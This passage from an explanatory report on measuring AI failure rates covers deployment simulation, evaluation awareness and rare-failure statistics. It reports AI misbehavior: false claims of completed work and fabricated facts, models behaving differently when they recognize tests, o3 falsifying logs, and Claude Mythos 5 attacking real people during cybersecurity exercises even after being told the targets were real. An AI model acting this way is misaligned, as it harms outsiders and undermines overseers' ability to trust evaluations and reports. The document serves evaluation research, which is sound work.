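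WildChat did worst on six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents: false claims of completed work, promises of background work, fabricated facts, lies about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviors. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only 3.6 times across all the misalignment behaviors, and these six make up most of that group. Even so, the public data are weakest for the kind of behavior in the running example.

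This may be because few of the sampled conversations resemble a long session in which an agent could claim to have finished something. About 67% had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Pollsters would next reweight the volunteered conversations to match the population, for example by length, language and topic. Sheahan and Carroll report no reweighting of their random subset, so their results can't separate error caused by the wrong mix of conversations from error caused by differences between the volunteered conversations and others of the same type. In YouGov's 2015 poll, most of the error came from differences between respondents and other people of the same type. Reweighting WildChat might reduce the influence of the greetings, but it can't add tool-heavy sessions that the collection lacks.

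### When use changes after release

Even a perfect random sample of last month's conversations only shows how people used the model last month. If people start giving a more capable model longer and harder tasks, the forecast can be too low even though the simulation was accurate for the old mix of tasks. Evaluators who notice the change in the first week can reweight their results if the old traffic included enough tasks of that kind. Reweighting can't account for kinds of tasks that were absent from the old traffic.

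OpenAI replies that this kind of error was small in the releases it studied, as the factor of 2.5 indicates, and that fresher data could reduce it. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. They had drawn their prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent weeks would have been better. They also say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. All four models they studied belong to one series, and OpenAI released them within about seven months.

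Replay also fixes the earlier turns of each conversation, so the candidate model inherits the old model's mistakes and questions, along with the user's reactions to them. A candidate that asked for missing details at the start might never reach the point where the old model was likely to bluff. A candidate might also make a false claim early on and defend it for the rest of the conversation, which evaluators can't detect from a single new reply.

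Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation, and report that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Their comparison of prefixes is further evidence, because GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies. The factor of 2.5 therefore includes the effect of an inherited history as well as changes in what users ask. This evidence comes from chat, where conversations are shorter than an agent's sessions. For GPT-5.6 Sol's internal use, OpenAI took some prefixes from an unfinished version of the same model, which makes the inherited history more like the model's own.

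### Missing users and shared mistakes

The sampling frame also omits the groups listed earlier, such as enterprise customers. If those groups account for 40% of all replies and the model misbehaves three times as often in them, the overall rate is 1.8 times the one OpenAI measures. The frame also misses people who stopped using ChatGPT because it misled them, since they have no recent conversations to replay. OpenAI does not try to correct for these omissions and describes its rates as most representative of the traffic that remains.

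Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't expose these gaps, because OpenAI measures the outcomes on the same filtered traffic and with the same grader. A grader that misses half of all false completion reports will halve both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so the forecast will look accurate. Pollsters can check their forecasts against an election, which counts the votes of people who never answer polls. A closer equivalent to an election would be to have people check a random sample of replies, including some from the excluded groups where contracts and privacy rules allow it.

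Random sampling is also inefficient for rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for those. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes a newer tool, LASER, that uses classifiers to pick the conversations most worth evaluating.

### Access to the data

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods. Outside evaluators can copy the procedure but not the sample of real use. They also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

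Public conversations let evaluators compare models from different companies, which can't share private logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked an OpenAI model to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for severe misbehavior, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as poor refusals and invented facts. In that case, neither would reveal much about rare, severe behavior, and their agreement would be no more reassuring than that of the 2015 polls.

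To address the problem of access, OpenAI asks for better public datasets, with longer sessions and more tool use, and asks other companies to check those datasets against their own logs. Without those checks, outsiders can compare WildChat results with real rates only for OpenAI's models. WildChat may well predict failures better for those models than for other companies' models, because all of its conversations were originally with older ChatGPT models.

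## How can evaluators find causes they have not listed?

A random sample of real use gives the right failure rate even if nobody knows why the agent fails. Evaluators need to know the causes if they lack access to real use and have to decide what to put in their suite, or if they want to search for failures too rare to appear in a random sample. They can look for causes in the failures they have already collected, in experiments that change the tests, and in the results of many models on the same tests.

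### Grouping the failures

Medical imaging researchers faced this problem before language model evaluators did. A scan labeled "lung cancer" may show a solid or a subsolid tumor, near the center of the lung or at its edge. A system can detect lung cancer well on average while missing most tumors of one kind, and nobody will notice if the labels don't distinguish the kinds. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

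They used three techniques to detect such subsets: experts listed and labeled likely subsets in advance, someone read through the errors looking for patterns, or an algorithm clustered the cases without any labels. Evaluators already list subsets in advance when they choose strata, so only reading errors and clustering can reveal a cause that nobody has thought of. That cause may well be missing from the records. *Beyond Metadata*, a 2026 paper on hidden subgroups in medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about each image.

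Clustering can also miss causes, because the result depends on how the algorithm represents each case. Many methods use the tested model's internal representation. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so the representation may omit the differences in image quality that cause the errors. Similarly, an evaluator who clustered an agent's transcripts by topic could miss broken tools as a cause, because the affected sessions would be spread across the topics.

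The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a method for finding and clustering questions that language models get wrong, reports more clusters for models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86). *ProbeLLM* presents this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but the algorithm might form more clusters just because it has more failures to sort.

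### How many of the patterns are real?

Evaluators who try enough groupings will find a group with a high failure rate by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for checking such patterns, and measured how often it gets them wrong. It works as follows:

1. List yes/no properties of the tests, such as "the input is long", before looking at the errors. Split the tests into a discovery set and a holdout set.
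2. In the discovery set, compare the error rates of tests with and without each property.
3. Shuffle the yes/no labels among the tests to create fake properties, called decoys. Choose the lowest threshold at which the decoys suggest that at most 10% of the passing properties are flukes.
4. Report a property only if the difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

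For example, suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass some threshold. Since 6% of decoys pass, about 0.6 of the 10 real properties would pass by chance, which is 10% of the 6 that did.

Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 160 questions that required finding a code in a document full of tables. It got 58 wrong. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model failed 65% of the long-chain questions and 7.5% of the others.

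JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks. SliceLine, an algorithm that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, found groups in those samples, including one with a 93% error rate. One of the three properties that defined this group was how densely the text mentioned named entities. In a separate analysis, the difference in error rates for that property shrank from 36 percentage points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

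To measure false discoveries, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the tests 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was a coincidence. JANUS reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of the shuffles, depending on the dataset. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once, did so in only 1.4% to 1.6% when combined with the same holdout check. It also found the same six patterns in the table questions, so evaluators have little reason to prefer the decoys. The holdout check was more valuable, because without it JANUS would have reported a false pattern in up to 23% of the shuffles.

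This caution makes small audits miss most real causes. In simulations with 115 to 160 tests, when a property raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points or more.

In the running example, tool errors raise the rate of false completion reports by 29 percentage points, but the suite contains so few of them that evaluators might miss this cause even with 1,000 tests. Suppose they record tool errors along with 39 other properties and split the suite in half. Each half would contain about eight sessions with a tool error. By a rough calculation, the evaluators would confirm the link using Benjamini–Hochberg and the holdout check a little less than half the time. With 1,000 random sessions from real use, each half would contain about 60 tool errors, and they would almost certainly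 find the link.

### Varying features at random

Evaluators can introduce a possible cause themselves instead of waiting for it to appear in their tests. For example, they can break the tools in a randomly chosen half of the test sessions and compare the results. In the running example, 500 sessions with a broken tool would produce about 150 false reports, and 500 without would produce about 5. Because the broken tools are assigned at random, the difference must come from the tool and not from something that tends to accompany it. To estimate the overall rate of false reports, evaluators would need to weight the results by how often tools really break.

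It is tempting to change one feature at a time. The table questions show what this can miss. They vary five features, each with two settings, and the published error rates imply these results for two of them, with 40 questions in each cell:

| | Needed rows elsewhere in the tables | Needed rows near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short chain of lookups | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Long chain of lookups | 87.5% | 42.5% |

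Starting from the top left, lengthening the chain adds 75 points and moving the rows subtracts 10. A long chain with the rows near the end had a 42.5% error rate, 35 points below the 77.5% that someone would predict by testing each change alone and adding the effects. This 35-point *interaction* has a 95% interval from about 13 to 57, but its true size is probably smaller than 35 because SliceLine picked out this combination for its extreme error rate.

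An interaction can also hide a cause completely. In the earlier example, only long coding tasks caused trouble. An evaluator who started with short writing tasks would see no change from only making them longer or only switching to coding.

A *factorial design* tests combinations of features. Ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test thoroughly. Evaluators can instead set all ten features at random for each test. With 1,000 tests, each feature is present in about 500, and any two features occur together in about 250. Changing one feature at a time would divide the same 1,000 tests among 11 versions of the task, with about 91 tests each, so the standard error for each feature's effect would be more than twice as large.

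The causes of rare behaviors remain difficult to find. If the agent misreports in about 1.5% of tests, the standard error is roughly 0.8 percentage points for the effect of one feature and 1.5 percentage points for an interaction between two, so only strong effects will be detectable.

Evaluators can vary only features that someone has thought of, so this method works best after a search through the failures. *TRUE* (2026) combines the two for reasoning problems. It groups a model's mistakes and proposes conditions that might explain each group. It then adds those conditions to problems the model solved and removes them from problems it failed. If a condition merely accompanied the mistakes, adding or removing it should make little difference.

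### Patterns across many models

A third source of evidence is how different models do on the same tests. If agents that misreport on one task also tend to misreport on certain others, those tasks may have something in common that nobody has named. *Factor models*, which psychologists developed to study test scores, look for such common dimensions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives a version for yes/no results. Applied to failures, the probability that model $i$ fails test $j$ is

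$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(U_i^\top V_j + Z_j)$$

$U_i$ lists model $i$'s positions on the hidden dimensions, $V_j$ lists how strongly test $j$ depends on each dimension, and $Z_j$ reflects how often models in general fail the test. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

Evaluators must first decide how many dimensions there are. They calculate the correlations between tests and extract the *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the variation each dimension accounts for. If 20 tests were uncorrelated and evaluators had results from unlimited models, every eigenvalue would be 1. With only 100 models, chance would raise the largest to about 2. In *parallel analysis*, evaluators therefore compare the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size, and keep only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger.

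In the chapter's example, two eigenvalues out of 20 pass this test. Ten verbal questions depend mainly on one dimension and ten quantitative questions on the other, so a single "reasoning" score would mix two separate abilities. The last step is to hide some results, fit the factor model to the rest, and check whether it predicts the hidden ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, factor models typically rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 92% to 97% of the time when the hidden results are scattered at random. A stricter check is to predict results for models or tests that were left out of the fitting entirely.

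A factor model can't reveal a dimension that none of the tests touch. If every tool in the suite works, no analysis of the results will show that broken tools matter. The agents must also differ in how much the dimension affects them. If broken tools raised every agent's odds of misreporting by the same factor, the tasks with broken tools would get a higher $Z_j$, but no new dimension would appear. Factor models therefore find what distinguishes agents from one another, which may not be what makes all of them fail.

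### Predictors and causes

Grouping failures and comparing models reveal only associations, and a feature can predict failure without causing it. In the running example, the agent often repeats commands after a tool error. About 8% of test sessions with a repeated command contain a false report, compared with 1% of other sessions, so an audit could easily flag repetition, even though preventing it would not reduce false reports.

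The distinction also matters for estimating rates. An association that depends on the mix of situations can change when the mix changes, which is why repeated commands were such a poor proxy for tool errors. The effect of an actual cause is more likely to stay the same.

### Does the situation look like a test?

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and this *evaluation awareness* is one candidate cause of the target behavior. Every test suite contains too much of it because test situations look like tests more often than real ones do, however carefully evaluators choose the topics and lengths. If recognition also changes behavior, it meets both conditions in the bias formula, much as interest in politics affected both who answered the 2015 polls and how they voted.

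Researchers usually measure whether a model recognizes a test by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), part of a collaboration with the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied the model o3 at different stages of its training. The paper uses *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, which is broader than recognizing a test. The other large set of measurements comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models through 100 invented cybersecurity exercises.

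| Situations | What the model's reasoning or answers showed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built behavior tests, o3 early in training | Identified a test of its behavior | 2% |
| The same tests, o3 later in training | Identified a test of its behavior | 20.6% |
| AISI's exercises, Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be a test of its behavior | 2% |
| AISI's exercises, Claude Mythos 5 | Identified such a test when asked about the purpose | 45% |
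| AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | 89% |
| Replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra | Mentioned a possible test | 9.6% |
| OpenAI's internal use, several models | Mentioned a possible simulation | 0.76% |
| ChatGPT traffic | Metagaming (share of replies) | about 0.03% |

These measures are too different to compare exactly, but hand-built tests clearly prompt such reasoning far more often than real use does. Deployment simulation, which starts from real tasks, falls in between.

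If recognizing a test only makes a model behave better, the share of tests it recognizes limits how far the suite can underestimate the rate of false reports. Suppose the true rate is 4.5%, the model recognizes 20.6% of the tests and never misreports in those, and the remaining tests match real use. The suite would then give a rate of about 3.6%, which is a fifth too low. If the model recognized 89% of the tests, the suite would give only 0.5%.

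### Recognition can push the rate in either direction

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they recognize a test. An earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that o3's remarks about being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 attempted a seriously unauthorized action against outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three newer Anthropic models. The newer models also suspected much more often that their behavior was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from better recognition of tests.

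Other results point the opposite way. In one OpenAI test, a high score would supposedly block a model's release. Between late in o3's capabilities training and the released model, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5% of runs to 54.5%, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated, but it still attempted the unauthorized action in 32% of runs.

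Part of the explanation may be that "this is a test" can mean either that someone is checking the model's conduct or that its surroundings are simulated. The first belief gives the model a reason to behave well, while the second may lead it to conclude that nothing it does can hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore warn that suspicion of a behavior test could make measured rates too low and belief in a simulation could make them too high. Evaluators who record both as "evaluation awareness" could find no overall effect even when each belief has a large one.

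The OpenAI test most relevant to false completion reports gives an agent an impossible coding task and checks whether it claims to have finished. In this test, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 62.1% of runs late in capabilities training and 58.3% after release. So the usual way of testing for this behavior often makes o3 think about how someone will judge its work.

### Telling a model that its surroundings are real

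Comparing runs where the model recognizes that it is being tested with runs where it doesn't shows only an association, since the tests that look most artificial may differ in other ways. Changing what the model has reason to believe is more informative. Two investigations did this after Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

During AISI's testing in July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it referred to the people it targeted as "personas" who were part of the exercise.

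Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run with simulated tools. Before the model continued, they edited the summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They tested nine different numbers of edits, from none to all 16, running 25 replays for each and choosing the edits at random. With about four or more edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether continuing would harm a real person. But it continued in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

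The instruction changed what the model did, while the facts changed only what it said. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 misbehaved only because it thought the target was simulated. Because the edits were random, the researchers could in principle have estimated the effect of each one, but when the model continues every time, there is no variation to explain.

Anthropic found much the same in a separate incident, described in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). The exercise instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, the model judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, its reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems.

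Anthropic then replayed part of the run with stronger signs that the target was real. At one decision point, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from following its original route, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated alternative.

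A different Anthropic model responded strongly to the same kind of information. The model backed down in every replay after Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, in 14% of replays after a neutral insertion, and in none after a statement that the surroundings were simulated. Beliefs about whether the surroundings are real can therefore cause misbehavior in one model and have little effect in another.

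The replays also start partway through a run, after the model has settled on a plan, so they may hide the effect of knowing the truth from the beginning. Anthropic found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A factorial experiment could separate these effects by varying both the signs that the situation is real and when they appear.

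### Weighting by recognition

Since models rarely mention tests in real use, evaluators might give nearly all the weight to tests in which the model doesn't mention one. But models may not always write down their suspicions, so they might have recognized many of these tests without saying so. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavior test in only 2% of AISI's exercises but identified such a test in 45% when asked. The question may have prompted some of those answers, and no one knows how many.

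Further training can make the written signs less reliable. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between late capabilities training and release, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

Models also mistake real situations for tests, as the incidents show, so evaluators can't assume that the target population contains no situations that models take for tests. A perfectly realistic suite would contain too little of this mistake. In its earlier suite, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.

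## What can be inferred about situations no test has covered?

Evaluators can't list every situation their test suite misses, but they can sometimes infer an upper limit on the harm those situations could cause. This is simplest when a random sample of real use contains no failures.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

If the true failure rate is $\theta$, then $n$ independent random tests all pass with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

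$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the *rule of three* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. It works well for samples of more than 30. If 3,000 sessions contain no false completion reports, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the rate of such reports.

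Showing a much lower failure rate takes far more tests. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calculates that about 4.6 million random tests must pass to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million runs. This bound covers only failures that the grader can detect.

An agent can fail every time in a particular situation even when the bound on its overall failure rate is correct. Suppose an agent fails whenever a trigger is present and never otherwise, and the trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. The chance that 3,000 random sessions include the trigger is $1-0.9999^{3000}$, or about 26%. About three times in four, the evaluators would see no failures and report a rate below 0.1%. That bound would be correct, because the true rate is 0.01%, but the agent would still fail about 10,000 times in 100 million sessions. A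 user whose work always involves the trigger would see it fail every time. The evaluators would need about 30,000 random sessions to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a company must choose between a new agent that passed all 3,000 tests and an old one known to fail 0.05% of the time. If the company assumes that the new agent fails at the upper bound of 0.1%, it will keep the old one, even though an agent with a 0.05% failure rate would have only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

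*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions. It recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a *prior*, a judgment of how plausible each rate was before the tests. When there are no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the expected rate after 3,000 clean tests is about 0.033%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives half that. The paper therefore favors priors based on real information, which for an evaluator might be the failure rates of earlier models.

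### How much of real use is still unseen?

Evaluators can estimate how much their sample missed by counting the types of situations they saw only once. Suppose they sort 10,000 random conversations into types, such as "fixing a failing test in a Python project", and 320 types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing* estimate is that 320/10,000, or 3.2%, of real use belongs to types they have not yet seen.

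To see why, take one conversation out of the sample and ask whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It doesn't for exactly 320 of the 10,000 conversations. A random conversation therefore had about a 3.2% chance of being new to a sample of 9,999, and adding one more conversation to the sample barely changes that. In symbols, if type $j$ makes up a share $q_j$ of real use, the expected number of types seen once, divided by $n$, is

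$$\sum_j q_j(1-q_j)^{n-1}$$

This is also the expected share of use belonging to types that $n-1$ random draws would miss. The argument requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are.

The estimate requires random sampling. If test writers had invented the 10,000 conversations, 3.2% would estimate the chance that the next conversation they invent is of a new type, which is irrelevant to what users will do. If they had a quota of at least two tests per type, no type would appear only once and the estimate would be zero.

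The estimate also depends on how the evaluators define a type. With 30 broad topics, they would probably see each one many times and conclude that they had missed nothing. If they counted every distinct wording as a type, nearly all of real use would count as unseen. Defining types by topic would also not reveal that the tests included too few tool errors.

The 3.2% is the share of use that falls in unseen types, not a failure rate. If none of the 10,000 conversations contained a failure, the rule of three puts the overall failure rate below 0.03%. Even if all failures were in unseen types, the agent would fail in at most about 1% of those conversations (0.03% divided by 3.2%). That is an average across unseen types, so the agent could still fail every time in a few of them.

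### Counting species of software behavior

Ecologists use the same methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to crash other software. Böhme treats each input as an animal whose species is defined by the path the input takes through the code and whether it causes a crash. The first crash is therefore always a new species, even on a familiar path, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes the first crash.

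In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a library that reads image files:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The fuzzer never found a crash, so the estimate of 7 in a million is a very loose upper bound on the crash rate. If the inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have given a bound about 150 times lower. The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop fuzzing, since after a day the fuzzer was finding very little new.

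Böhme also estimated how many paths the fuzzer could ever find, using the numbers of paths seen once and twice. This estimate was less stable, falling from about 6,400 after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24. The second figure was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

Fuzzers modify inputs that have already reached new code rather than sampling at random, so one discovery can lead to many others. Ten minutes into the run, the tests had executed 70.5% of the code. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% after five more minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In tests on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate despite this bias and improved as the runs got longer. But they apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Automated searches for AI failures, in which one model keeps rewriting the prompts that worked best on another, have both limitations.

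### Does it help to divide inputs into groups?

Even a good estimate of how much is unseen doesn't show where the failures are. Software testers have long disagreed about whether to divide a program's possible inputs into groups and test every group (*partition testing*) or draw inputs at random. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books from the 1970s, one calling random testing probably the poorest method available and the other recommending it for a program's final tests.

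Simulations in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) found that random testing may often take less effort than partition testing to be equally effective, even though partition testing leaves no group of inputs untested. According to Hamlet and Taylor's description of the setup, the simulated programs had 25 or 50 groups of inputs, and partition testing ran one test in each. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise failed on less than 5% of them. Partition testing was slightly more likely to find a failure, but 32 random tests did as well as 25 partitioned ones. Random testing is therefore the better choice if dividing up the inputs adds more than about 28% to the effort per test.

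Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulations with different numbers of groups, tests and failures. In those runs, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. The gap grew when they made random inputs less likely to come from the groups with high failure rates. In one of these later simulations, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts more tests where the failures are.

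*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) uses mathematical analysis instead of simulation to explain why partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. Suppose a program fails on 9% of inputs, and a tester who can run two tests divides the inputs into two groups, one with a tenth of them and the other with the rest. Two tests chosen at random from all inputs have about a 17% chance of finding a failure. One test from each group has a 90% chance if all the failing inputs are in the small group, but only a 10% chance if they are all in the large one.

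| Where the failures are | Two random tests find a failure | One test per group finds a failure |
|---|---|---|
| In 90% of the small group's inputs | 17.2% | 90% |
| In 10% of the large group's inputs | 17.2% | 10% |

Two random tests both pass with probability 0.91², wherever the failures are. Running one test per group puts half of the tests on a tenth of the inputs, which works very well if the failures are in that tenth but otherwise wastes a test. A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can't tell which case applies.

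Chen and colleagues show that only one allocation is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. It gives each group a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs, the same proportional rule that serves as a safe default for estimating a rate. If group $i$ has share $w_i$ and failure rate $\theta_i$, all $n$ tests pass with probability

$$\left[\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{w_i}\right]^n \le \left[\sum_i w_i(1-\theta_i)\right]^n = (1-\theta)^n$$

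The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. In the example above, one of ten tests would go to the small group and nine to the large one. Together, the ten tests would find a failure 90% of the time in the first case and 61.3% in the second, compared with 61.1% for ten random tests. The gain is usually modest. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on programs with planted errors, in which a version of this method beat random testing by an average of 7.5%.

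Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that the earlier comparisons were unfair to partition testing because they treated each group's failure rate as known, although the rates are uncertain before testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing does at least as well as random testing, and with $k$ groups it can be up to $k$ times as likely to find a failure.

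For example, suppose there are ten groups, and one contains nearly all the inputs. Each group independently has a 5% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails. Running one test in each group would find a failure 40% of the time. Ten random tests would nearly all land in the big group and give the same result, so they would find a failure only a little more than 5% of the time.

Gutjahr's assumption means that a rare situation is as likely to cause a failure as a common one. This seems reasonable for an AI system, though it may understate the risk in rare situations, since developers have probably seen and fixed more failures in common use. Under this assumption, partition testing is a good way to find out whether an agent ever fails, but not how often it fails.

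Hamlet and Taylor warn against treating a clean result as evidence of a low failure rate. If a program passes 100 tests, one from each of 100 groups of inputs, a tester can be confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs, however carefully the tester chose the groups. They add that once developers have fixed the faults a set of tests exposed, passing those tests means little. This is a problem for any AI company that trains a model on the failures from its test suite and then reports a clean result on the same suite. For catastrophic failures, though, they consider testing by group (partition testing) the only option, because random tests may never encounter one before the software is in use.

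### Forecasting failures from near misses

All these methods count a passed test as a pass, even if the model almost failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, use the near misses to forecast failures that have not happened yet. A model that refuses a harmful request today might comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same request. They call this the request's *elicitation probability*, $p$, and forecast how high it will be for the worst request in a much larger set:

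1. Draw some requests, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the requests the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate $p$ for each one, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest.
4. Plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer requests.

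Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the straight-line trend holds, the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. Evaluators who had never seen a failure would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 requests to elicit the behavior one time in ten.

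The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for language models but do not prove it.

A test of the method used 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests came within a factor of ten of the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error.

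Some of the forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

The researchers also forecast the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, when few or no evaluation requests exceeded it. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. In a separate test, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11. A model's answers to such questions also may not match what it would do as an agent.

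Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment requests come from the same distribution, but they note that attackers adapt and people put models to new uses. They did not test the forecasts on sets more than a thousand times as large as the evaluation set, though they expect the trend to continue beyond that size.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic", estimating the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. That extrapolation is much shorter than those in the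 Anthropic study.

They divide the forecast's error into three parts:

- **Noise** from having only a few high scores. With the usual method of fitting the line, this tends to make the forecast too high.
- **Curvature**, when the scores don't follow a straight line. This can push the forecast either way.
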